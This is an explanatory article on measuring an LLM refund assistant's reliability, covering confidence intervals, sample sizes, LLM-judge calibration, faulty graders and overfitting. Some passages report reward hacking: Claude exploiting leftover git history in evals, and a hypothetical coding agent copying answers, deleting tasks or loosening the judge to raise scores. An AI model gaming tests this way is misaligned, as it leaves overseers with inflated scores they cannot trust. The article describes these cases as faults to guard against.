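| 140 | 133 | 95% |
| 500 | 464 | 92.8% |
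| 1,000 | 919 | 91.9% |

This standard is hard to meet for an assistant that is only slightly better than the mark. An assistant with a true success rate of 92% would make money for the shop, but the team would have to test about 860 requests to have just a 50% chance of showing that it beats the mark.

Many teams use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). It is unreliable when nearly every case passes. For 50 passes in 50, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the assistant could never fail, whereas Wilson's interval runs from 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that CLT-based methods are unsuitable for evals with fewer than a few hundred cases because their error bars are usually too narrow.

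Product managers should also ask what an error bar represents. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes AI companies for nearly always showing standard errors when their charts include error bars at all. A range of one standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. Reporting "90% ± 4" for the shop's 50 requests would show the standard error, making the result look more precise than it is.

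A team can also get a good score by trying often enough. An assistant with a true success rate of 85% has about a 22% chance of passing at least 45 of 50 randomly chosen requests, or 90%. If the team tests it on four fresh sets of 50, the chance that at least one set reaches 90% is about 63%. The team should decide in advance how many requests to test, and count all of them.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests the team sampled and how the model responded. Mistakes by the grader can still push the score in the same direction, however many requests the team tests.

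### Ruling out rare failures

The shop also set a limit on harm: the assistant may wrongly refuse no more than one in 100 people entitled to a refund. An assistant that wrongly refuses exactly 1% would still get through 100 such requests without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99^100). To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials that such a clean run would be unlikely:

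0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 300

If n trials produce no failures, the team can rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Fifty trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 6%. If there is one failure, the team needs about 470 trials in total to support the 1% limit.

Privacy leaks are much harder to rule out this way. Showing that the assistant reveals a customer's address in fewer than one in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 trials without a leak. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) recommends treating rare safety failures separately, because seeing none in a test suite doesn't prove that their probability is zero.

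A team can run fewer trials if it tests the inputs most likely to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three models on school-level maths problems with varying details and found that the failures were systematic rather than random. By focusing on the inputs most prone to failure, they measured reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling would have needed. The shop's extra privacy tasks, like the one about the sister's kettle, could also reveal a fault quickly. But to estimate how many customers the fault would affect, the team would also need to know how common such requests are.

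### Meeting several criteria at once

The 90% mark applies to whole cases, and a case succeeds only if it meets all five of the shop's mandatory criteria. If the assistant meets each criterion 95% of the time and failures are independent, its "pass all" rate is only 77%, so an assistant with five scores of 95% on a dashboard could still lose money. To reach 90% overall, it would have to meet each criterion about 98% of the time.

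Failures on different criteria are rarely independent. If the assistant retrieves last year's returns policy, it may get the decision, the amount and the explanation wrong in the same conversation. If each of five criteria is met in 95% of cases, the share of cases that meet all five could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if the same cases fail every criterion, and 75% if no case fails more than one. The team can measure this "pass all" rate directly and calculate a confidence interval for it.

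### Repeated trials and new customers

Running 50 tasks six times each gives the team 300 results without writing more tasks, but these are weaker evidence than results from 300 different customers. If the assistant correctly refunds the same cracked kettle 300 times, the team learns a lot about how it handles that message but almost nothing about how it would handle one about a parcel left with a neighbour.

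How much repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. With n tasks drawn at random and m trials of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √((B + W/m) / n)

B is the variance between tasks, meaning how much their true success rates differ. W is the variance within tasks, meaning how much one task's results vary between trials, averaged over the tasks. Running more trials per task shrinks only the part that comes from W.

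In the eval where half the tasks always pass and half pass 50% of the time, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.125. With 50 tasks and one trial each, the standard error is 6.1 points. Running each task six times reduces it to 4.1 points, but no number of trials can bring it below 3.5. A team that treated the 300 results as if they came from 300 separate customers would report a standard error of 2.5 points. The 300 results give about as much precision as single trials of 112 different requests.

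*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, notes that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. This would happen, for example, if a team ran every task ten times and each task gave the same result every time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reported standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

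The remedy is to keep all the results of one task together. In a method called the bootstrap, a computer draws tasks at random from the eval, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Because it draws each task with all its trials, repeated trials aren't treated as separate tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this approach for questions with several paraphrases, since rewording a question doesn't make it an independent one. Humanity's First Exam does the same with its families, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

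Different tasks can also fail for a shared reason. Anthropic gives the example of a test environment that runs short of memory, causing several trials to fail together. Similarly, if the shop's test database goes down for ten minutes, that one problem may cause 20 tasks to fail. The team should fix the database and run those tasks again.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Teams often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which is easier to establish than the success rate among customers. Suppose the old prompt passes 80 of 100 tasks and a new one passes 88. If the team had tested each prompt on its own random set of 100 requests, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +18 points, because the new prompt might have been tested on easier requests.

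If both prompts face the same 100 tasks, neither can have an easier set, and the team can compare them task by task.

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 79 | 1 |
| Old prompt fails | 9 | 11 |

The 90 tasks on which the prompts agree don't help choose between them. On the other ten, the new prompt did better on nine and worse on one. If the prompts were equally good, each of these ten tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and Liang suggests tests of this kind for comparing candidate systems.

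The comparison also gives the team ten pairs of transcripts to read. The team should start with the task that the new prompt broke. If the assistant now reveals someone else's order, nine improvements on other tasks don't make up for it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question, and sampling several answers to each question to reduce the remaining noise. If a task passes once with the new prompt and fails once with the old, the difference may be due to chance, and five trials with each prompt would make that clearer. The paper advises against changing the temperature to reduce variation. An eval at another temperature would also test a different assistant from the one customers use.

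The number of tasks a paired comparison needs is roughly

n ≈ 8c / d²

where c is the share of tasks on which the two versions give different results and d is the difference in their pass rates. This formula uses the same standards of detection and significance as the one for A/B tests. In the example c is 0.10 and d is 0.08, so about 125 tasks are enough. With separate random sets, each version would need about 340. To detect an improvement of two points with the same share of disagreements, even a paired comparison needs about 2,000 tasks.

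Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes what can happen without this calculation. The software company wanted to switch to a model that was 70% cheaper. The cheaper model scored 55.9% on the company's eval, against 63.1% for the current one, and the error bars overlapped. The team then worked out that its eval could detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Most of the changes it released, such as small prompt edits, were worth one to three points, so it had been drawing conclusions from differences too small for the eval to detect.

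When a team runs two versions on the same eval, it should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because overlapping error bars don't show that the versions are equally good.

### When 20 to 50 tasks are enough

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough to show up in small samples. More mature agents may need larger and harder evals.

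Suppose an early version of the shop's assistant passes 10 of 30 tasks, and a new retrieval step raises that to 20 by fixing 11 tasks and breaking one. If the step made no real difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so 30 tasks are plenty for this decision. Some early failures need no statistics. If the assistant announces refunds it never makes, one transcript is enough to start fixing the problem.

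The same 30 tasks can't show that the assistant meets a 90% pass mark, because even if it passed all of them, the confidence interval would start at 89%. These early tasks also come from known failures, so they aren't a random sample of customers' requests. A team that fixes every one of them still doesn't know how many customers the assistant will serve correctly.

The shop can use the small set for everyday work and prepare a larger random sample for the pass mark. Somebody who knows the returns policy must decide the right result for each request in that sample. At five minutes a request, 140 requests take about 12 hours. That is too much work for every change of wording, but reasonable before the shop lets the assistant pay refunds without approval.

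## When an eval score misstates success

A score with a narrow confidence interval can still be wrong, because the grader may accept bad answers, a task may be impossible, or engineers may have tuned the assistant to the test.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

The shop requires every amount, date and promise in a reply to match the records and the policy. An LLM judge grades replies on this accuracy criterion. To check the judge, the returns manager grades 200 replies without seeing its verdicts.

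| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good replies | 98 | 2 |
| 100 bad replies | 40 | 60 |

The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of good replies it passes, is 98%. Its *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of bad replies it fails, is 60%. Some guides, including Husain and Shankar's FAQ, count a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names.

The judge and the manager agree on 158 of the 200 replies, or 79%. In a random sample with only 5% bad replies, the same judge would agree with the manager 96% of the time, yet it would pass 40% of the bad ones. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives an extreme case in which 90% of the test data deserves a pass, so a judge that passes everything scores 90% without catching any failures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) over precision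 because they stay the same however rare failures are.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts graded part of the same feedback. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything (92.5%). The models are old and the study covers one kind of task, but when failures are rare, any judge can miss most of them and still agree with experts most of the time.

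A team therefore needs plenty of bad outputs to test a judge on. Yan recommends at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more labelled outputs, and gets more failures by running smaller, weaker models on the same requests. Yan avoids asking a strong model to invent mistakes because those mistakes tend to be too obvious or too subtle.

Husain and Shankar divide the labelled outputs into three sets. They use 10–20% as possible examples in the judge's instructions, 40–45% to find where the judge disagrees with the labels and revise those instructions, and the rest for one final check. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for coding agents, has the team revise the judge until TPR and TNR both exceed 90% on the second set. With few bad outputs, though, the measured TNR is imprecise. If a judge catches 27 of 30 bad outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its TNR runs from 74%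 to 97%.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 86% of the replies in a new eval run. Let θ be the share that are really good. The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones:

observed = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed = (TPR + TNR − 1) × θ + 1 − TNR

and therefore

θ = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, θ = (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.46 / 0.58, or about 79%. Accuracy is one of the shop's mandatory criteria, so at most about 79% of cases can succeed, which is below the 90% pass mark.

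Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The direction changes where the true rate equals

(1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

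The shop's judge overrates any assistant that is right less than about 95% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' example, where the judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, it overrates assistants that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. That judge would give an assistant that is right 95% of the time a score of only 87%, so the shop might hold back an assistant that met its target.

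The correction is itself uncertain because the team has only estimated TPR and TNR. With 500 replies in the eval and the manager's 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 72% to 88%. With half as many labels and the same rates, the interval widens to 71% to 91%, which now includes the 90% mark.

The manager could instead grade 200 randomly chosen replies and ignore the judge. If 79% passed, the interval would be narrower, from about 73% to 84%. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, for a fixed number of human labels, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate on Chatbot Arena than human grading alone. Chatbot Arena is a set of people's preferences between models' answers. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve precision. For a single release decision, the shop may therefore do better with the manager's grades. A judge becomes more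 useful when the team can apply the same labels to dozens of later eval runs.

The team can reuse the labels only if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. Suppose the old assistant is accurate 80% of the time and a new version 78%. The new version's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge catches 30% of them instead of 60% and passes 92% of its replies. The team corrects that figure to 89% using the old rates and concludes that accuracy has risen by nine points, when it has fallen by two.

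*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, in a comparison of two small models on exam questions. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models ranked the worse model higher, with high confidence.

That sum is also the denominator of the formula, so a small value magnifies every error. A one-point error in the observed score moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points at the shop's value of 0.58, and by 11 points at 0.09. Fiedler advises checking the judge separately on each model before trusting a comparison. For the shop, the manager would label some good and bad replies from both versions.

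### How reliable judges are

LLM judges can agree very closely with experts. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of agents that respond to computer break-ins, used three LLM judges given the same grading instructions. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement between the expert and the judges, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.94. Their scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints, and the judges were slightly stricter.

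Larger studies of more general judging are less encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two answers, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for every model. The model with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

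Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure also leaves out comparisons that people rated as ties, and that omission probably accounts for much of the difference. On RewardBench, where each pair has a known better answer, the gap averaged only 10 points.

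As a judge, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdicts. Yet it favoured one position so strongly that answers placed there won about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. Getting the same result from a judge twice is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

Newer judges still have this bias to varying degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none in that study. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. The shop's accuracy judge evaluates one reply at a time, so order can't affect it. When the shop compares two prompts for warmth, it can follow Yan's advice to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

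Whether judges show a bias related to answer length depends on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, and the MiniMax judges showed a bias of roughly 0.13 on the study's measure. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges remained susceptible. A team can check its own judge by adding an empty but pleasant paragraph to some failed replies and seeing whether any now pass.

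Using several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote from repeated runs of a small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Jain and colleagues had more success with a veto, which rejected an output if at least four of the 14 judges objected. It still caught only 31% of the invalid outputs, compared with 19% for a majority vote.

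Changing the judge can change a score even if the assistant stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same judge at temperature 1 agreed 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges agreed 76% of the time. A 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer describes a team whose judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the same test case because the underlying model had changed. The shop should fix the judge's model version where the provider allows it, and recheck its verdicts against the manager's labels after any change.

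The labels can also be wrong. Yan often sees kappas as low as 0.2–0.3 between human graders, and says that graders who are tired after reviewing hundreds of outputs can miss as many as half the defects. If the returns manager misses a wrong date and the judge catches it, the comparison counts the judge as wrong. The team should read the disagreements before rewriting the judge's instructions.

### Broken tasks and graders

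Graders written in code can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less constrained scaffold, the program that runs it as an agent.

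Anthropic gives no separate figures for fixing the grading bugs and loosening the scaffold, so the bugs may account for only part of the 53 points. The split matters to a product team because fixing a grader improves only the measurement, while loosening the scaffold also improves the product if customers use an assistant with the same restrictions.

A small mismatch between the instructions and the grader can also favour the wrong model. Several tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target did better. The shop would make a similar mistake if its policy allowed the assistant to refund up to $100 but its grader accepted only refunds below $100. A task with a refund of exactly $100 would reveal the fault.

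Sometimes the agent finds an answer that the task's designer didn't consider. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader counted this as a failure, but Anthropic says the model had found a better solution for the user, though the airline might disagree. If the shop's assistant found a permitted way around the 30-day limit, the product manager would have to decide whether to accept the result or close the loophole before a pass or fail would mean much.

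Faulty eval software can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, who had tested two models on an AI data analyst eval. The newer model scored nine points higher. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. These clauses happened to avoid a bug in the test harness. Once Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared.

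The software that records verdicts can fail as well. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing, often because the output did not have the expected format. Recovering most of them reduced the largest error of a 14-judge majority vote from 14.8% to 4.8%. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. A team should report missing verdicts separately instead of counting them as passes or failures.

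People are more likely to look for these faults when a score disappoints them. A leading model that scores 42% makes researchers suspicious, but a nine-point gain is good news, and Buleandra could easily have sent it on. A team that investigates only bad results will fix the bugs that lower its scores and miss the ones that raise them. It should read transcripts as carefully after a surprising improvement as after a disappointing score.

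### Fitting the assistant to the test

Even with sound tasks and graders, a score becomes less informative as people work to raise it. Suppose the assistant fails the task about the parcel left with a neighbour, and an engineer adds a line to the prompt: "If a neighbour took the parcel in, open a case for staff." The assistant now passes the task, but it may still wrongly refuse a customer whose parcel spent a month with a hotel receptionist. This is called *overfitting*, which means that the assistant has improved more on the test's examples than on the kind of request they represent.

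Overfitting can happen even if nobody tailors the prompt to a particular task in the eval. Suppose engineers try 20 rewordings of the prompt, none of which changes the true success rate, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of about three points. The best of the 20 will typically score five or six points above the true rate. If the engineers report that score, they will report a gain that doesn't exist.

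The usual remedy is to hold out some cases that nobody uses to choose or revise the prompt. If the assistant passes 96% of the development cases and 88% of the held-out ones, the engineers may have overfitted the prompt to the development cases. Chance could easily produce that gap with 50 cases in each set, but the same gap with 200 in each would be much stronger evidence of overfitting.

Held-out cases also become another development set if the team checks them after every change and keeps only the changes that score well. Husain and Shankar save their test set for a final check, and if they find overfitting, they start again with a new test set. A new set would mean more grading for the shop's returns manager, so the team should decide in advance which releases justify using the held-out cases.

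### When customers' requests change

Held-out cases reveal overfitting, but if they come from the same set of old requests as the development cases, they have the same gaps. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture that arrives in several parcels, and requests about missing parcels grow to 15% of the total. The assistant handles 60% of them correctly and 94% of everything else. An eval with no missing-parcel requests will still show 94%, but the true rate will be 89%, just below the pass mark.

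The team can find such changes by regularly adding fresh requests from real use. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh transcripts in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. Some should be chosen at random, because customers' complaints and automatic filters help find more cases of known problems but can miss failures that customers don't notice and no filter covers.

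Updating the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If the assistant scored 93% on the spring set and 90% on the autumn set, the autumn tasks may simply be harder. The team can check by running the spring version of the assistant on the autumn tasks. Husain and Shankar also recommend product metrics for tracking progress over longer periods.

Even fresh samples contain only requests that customers have already sent, so they can't cover a product the shop will launch next month. They may also include too few requests for exchanges if customers have learned that the assistant can't handle them and stopped asking.

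### When the score has no room to rise

*Saturation* occurs when an agent passes every solvable task. If the shop's assistant passes 49 of 50 tasks, a much better model can pass only one more, or none if the remaining task is broken.

According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's evals tested coding in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built an eval that tested models as agents, which gave a much clearer picture of their progress. This is Anthropic's account of a customer's view of Anthropic's model, but any team could make the same mistake when choosing a model, since two models may look equal because the eval contains only work that both can do.

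Husain and Shankar say that a 70% pass rate may be more informative than 100%, because it shows that the tasks are difficult enough. That makes sense for a capability eval. But the shop shouldn't add difficult cases to the random sample it uses for its 90% pass mark, because the sample would no longer represent customers' requests. It can keep a separate set for harder requests, such as a message about three orders in which one item arrived broken and another never came.

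### When a coding agent raises the score

A product manager can now tell a coding agent, instead of an engineer, to "make this number go up." Mind the Product quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, describing a programmer who writes a specification and an evaluation function, starts the system at 7pm, and sees the results in the morning.

By morning, the agent may have tried far more versions than a person would. Husain and Shankar say that automated prompt tuning can require hundreds or thousands of evaluations. If an agent tried 1,000 useless rewordings under the same assumptions as before, the highest score would typically be almost ten points above the true rate, compared with five or six points for the best of an engineer's 20 rewordings. The held-out set therefore matters more, and the agent must not have access to it.

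The agent may also find ways to raise the score without improving the assistant. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a record of changes to files) left over from earlier trials. Anthropic recommends starting each trial from a clean environment and designing graders so that an agent can pass only by solving the problem. At the shop, a coding agent with access to the whole project could copy expected answers into the prompt, delete a difficult task or loosen the judge's instructions. An engineer could do the same, but would probably know that the product manager wanted better refund handling rather than a higher score.

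The shop can let the agent edit the assistant's prompt and tools but not the tasks, graders or pass mark. The shop should keep the held-out set on a system that the agent can't read, and run the final check there. A person should also read the changes, since a phrase like "the $60 kettle" in the prompt was probably copied from a test case.

Restricting access doesn't correct a judge that accepts bad replies. If the judge passes 40% of wrong replies, an agent can raise the score by making wrong replies more persuasive. The judge's TNR then falls, and the correction based on the old TNR no longer applies. OpenAI had a similar problem with human feedback when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The returns manager should therefore label replies from the agent's new version before the team trusts that version's score.

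Sometimes the team wants an agent to improve the judge. Husain and Shankar suggest giving the agent one specific failure to detect and human labels to match. An instruction like "Find all errors and keep improving" is too vague because it doesn't define what counts as an error. They also recommend first inspecting some disagreements between the judge and the human labels by hand. If the judge doesn't have access to the returns policy, rewording its instructions won't correct its mistakes about what the policy allows.

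### What reading transcripts can find

Reading transcripts helps with all these problems because it shows why a trial passed or failed. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the eval and read some of its transcripts. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* argues that teams with automated graders still need to sample and label outputs regularly.

Reading through trials is slow, especially when an agent runs for hours. Arize suggests software that places two runs side by side, shows where they diverge, and highlights cases in which people and the judge disagree. A language model can help find these cases, but a person who knows the product should decide what they mean. The review should include some trials that passed, because a lenient judge passes some that should have failed.

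A small sample will probably miss rare faults, and the reader still has to notice the ones it contains.

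## Whether people can state their criteria before seeing outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people's grading criteria change as they look at outputs, and named this *criteria drift*. The finding supports Shankar and Husain's advice to begin with error analysis. If criteria always drift, nobody can finish an eval before the feature has produced outputs to read.

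### EvalGen and its nine users

The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic graders. It works like this:

1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate graders for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge.
3. While the candidates run, the developer gives some outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
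4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those grades.

It measures agreement by combining the graders' true negative and true positive rates (TNR and TPR) in the way that the F1 score combines precision and recall:

alignment = 2 × TNR × TPR / (TNR + TPR)

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that takes no user input on which criteria matter. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four graders caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On notes from medical calls, the tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three graders instead of five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which may have biased the results in EvalGen's favor.

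They then watched nine practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built language-model products and answered a post on Twitter. The researchers supplied the task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they required only that most entries be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hashtag symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags meant. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see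 it."

Shankar and colleagues describe the problem as a catch-22. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find their criteria by grading outputs and asking what is wrong with the bad ones. Rough criteria are enough to get started, and several participants later changed their grades. One participant instead twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those grades reflected a criterion the participant no longer believed in.

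The researchers conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine" criteria before people judge outputs, but a study of nine people can't establish that. The participants were also new to the task and had no customers to answer to, so their views were probably less settled than a returns manager's views about refunds. Most had glanced through the outputs before using EvalGen, so the study doesn't show what criteria they would have written without seeing any.

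The study also contains evidence that people can state many of their criteria in advance. GPT-4 suggested criteria from the prompt alone, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. They usually deleted a few and added one or two. Recognising a good criterion on a list is easier than thinking of one, but most of the criteria did not depend on the outputs.

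*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour when it asked 12 people who used LLM judges at work to refine a model's scores for essays, job candidates, patients or products. Nine struggled to take in the variety of the data and discovered their criteria gradually. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Three researchers worked on both this study and EvalGen, so it is not an independent replication. However, the model in this study scored existing records instead of writing replies. People may therefore discover criteria by looking at cases of any kind, and the shop's returns manager has already seen thousands of cases.

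### New failures, new readings and new standards

"Criteria drift" covers several changes that have different consequences for the shop.

Suppose the assistant correctly refunds a cracked kettle, then recommends a more expensive one. The returns manager had never thought to forbid this because nobody on the staff would do it. The manager notices this new failure and adds the criterion "The reply doesn't try to sell anything to a customer with a complaint." The earlier grades remain valid for the criteria they covered, but someone has to check the old replies against the new criterion.

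The manager might instead reinterpret a criterion. The shop requires replies to acknowledge the customer's problem, and the manager has been passing replies that say "Thanks for letting us know." Then a customer writes that the kettle was a birthday present and arrived broken on the day. That phrase now seems inadequate, and the manager decides that acknowledging a problem means mentioning what went wrong. Some replies that passed earlier should now fail.

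A manager changes a standard by demanding more or less than before. Suppose the manager wanted refusals of no more than 60 words, but finds that every refusal so far has run to at least 80 and raises the limit to 100. The original limit may have been a poor guess, or the manager may have grown used to long-winded replies when customers haven't. The two EvalGen users who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns changed their standard in this sense, although Shankar and colleagues count it as reinterpretation.

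Grades can also change when the criteria haven't, because people are inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas, then another seven about three weeks later. One idea was in both sets, but the participants weren't told. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift.

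Individual ratings were much less stable. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points. Since both ratings contain error, the smallest change that would be convincing for one person is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher could change an idea's score from 4 to 8 without changing their standard. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities. These results fit random inconsistency at least as well as the drift suggested by the title. The study can't show whether people would have discovered new criteria, because everyone was given the same eight criteria.

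Repeating some items, as this study did, would also help the shop. The manager could regrade 100 old replies without seeing the earlier verdicts. If ten verdicts change, five in each direction, the manager is probably just inconsistent. If nine of the ten change from fail to pass, the manager has probably become more lenient.

These differences bear on whether criteria ever settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped their participants, because the criteria were adapting to the model's behaviour. They compare this to courts refining the law as new cases arrive. Their argument is convincing for new failures. If the shop switches to a model that writes longer replies, length may matter for the first time. But it doesn't follow that the manager's standards must keep changing too.

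### What people wrote before and after

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer comparison of criteria written before and after seeing outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. For each of three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, each person wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three models' answers and added or revised criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

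All the groups wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but on different subjects. These are some of the averages per person or model for nutrition.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before → after | Lay users, before → after | Models, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable wording | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Layout | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
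| Encouragement | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Fitting the advice to the person | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 1.2 |

The "after" figures count only criteria that people added or revised at that stage. People had little reason to write the same criterion twice, so a lower figure doesn't mean that anyone withdrew one.

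Before seeing any answers, the dietitians could say a lot about nutrition. One wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. But none of them wrote a criterion about clear wording or layout at that stage. The maths teachers also wrote nothing about layout at first, but after seeing answers they wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about it. Experts may take clear writing for granted until they see an answer that lacks it.

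They also missed some things within their own field. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. The dietitian already had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, but a list of named diets will always leave some out. A model wrote a more general criterion, that the answer should advise against "any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans". That covers the missing diets if the grader knows which ones are harmful.

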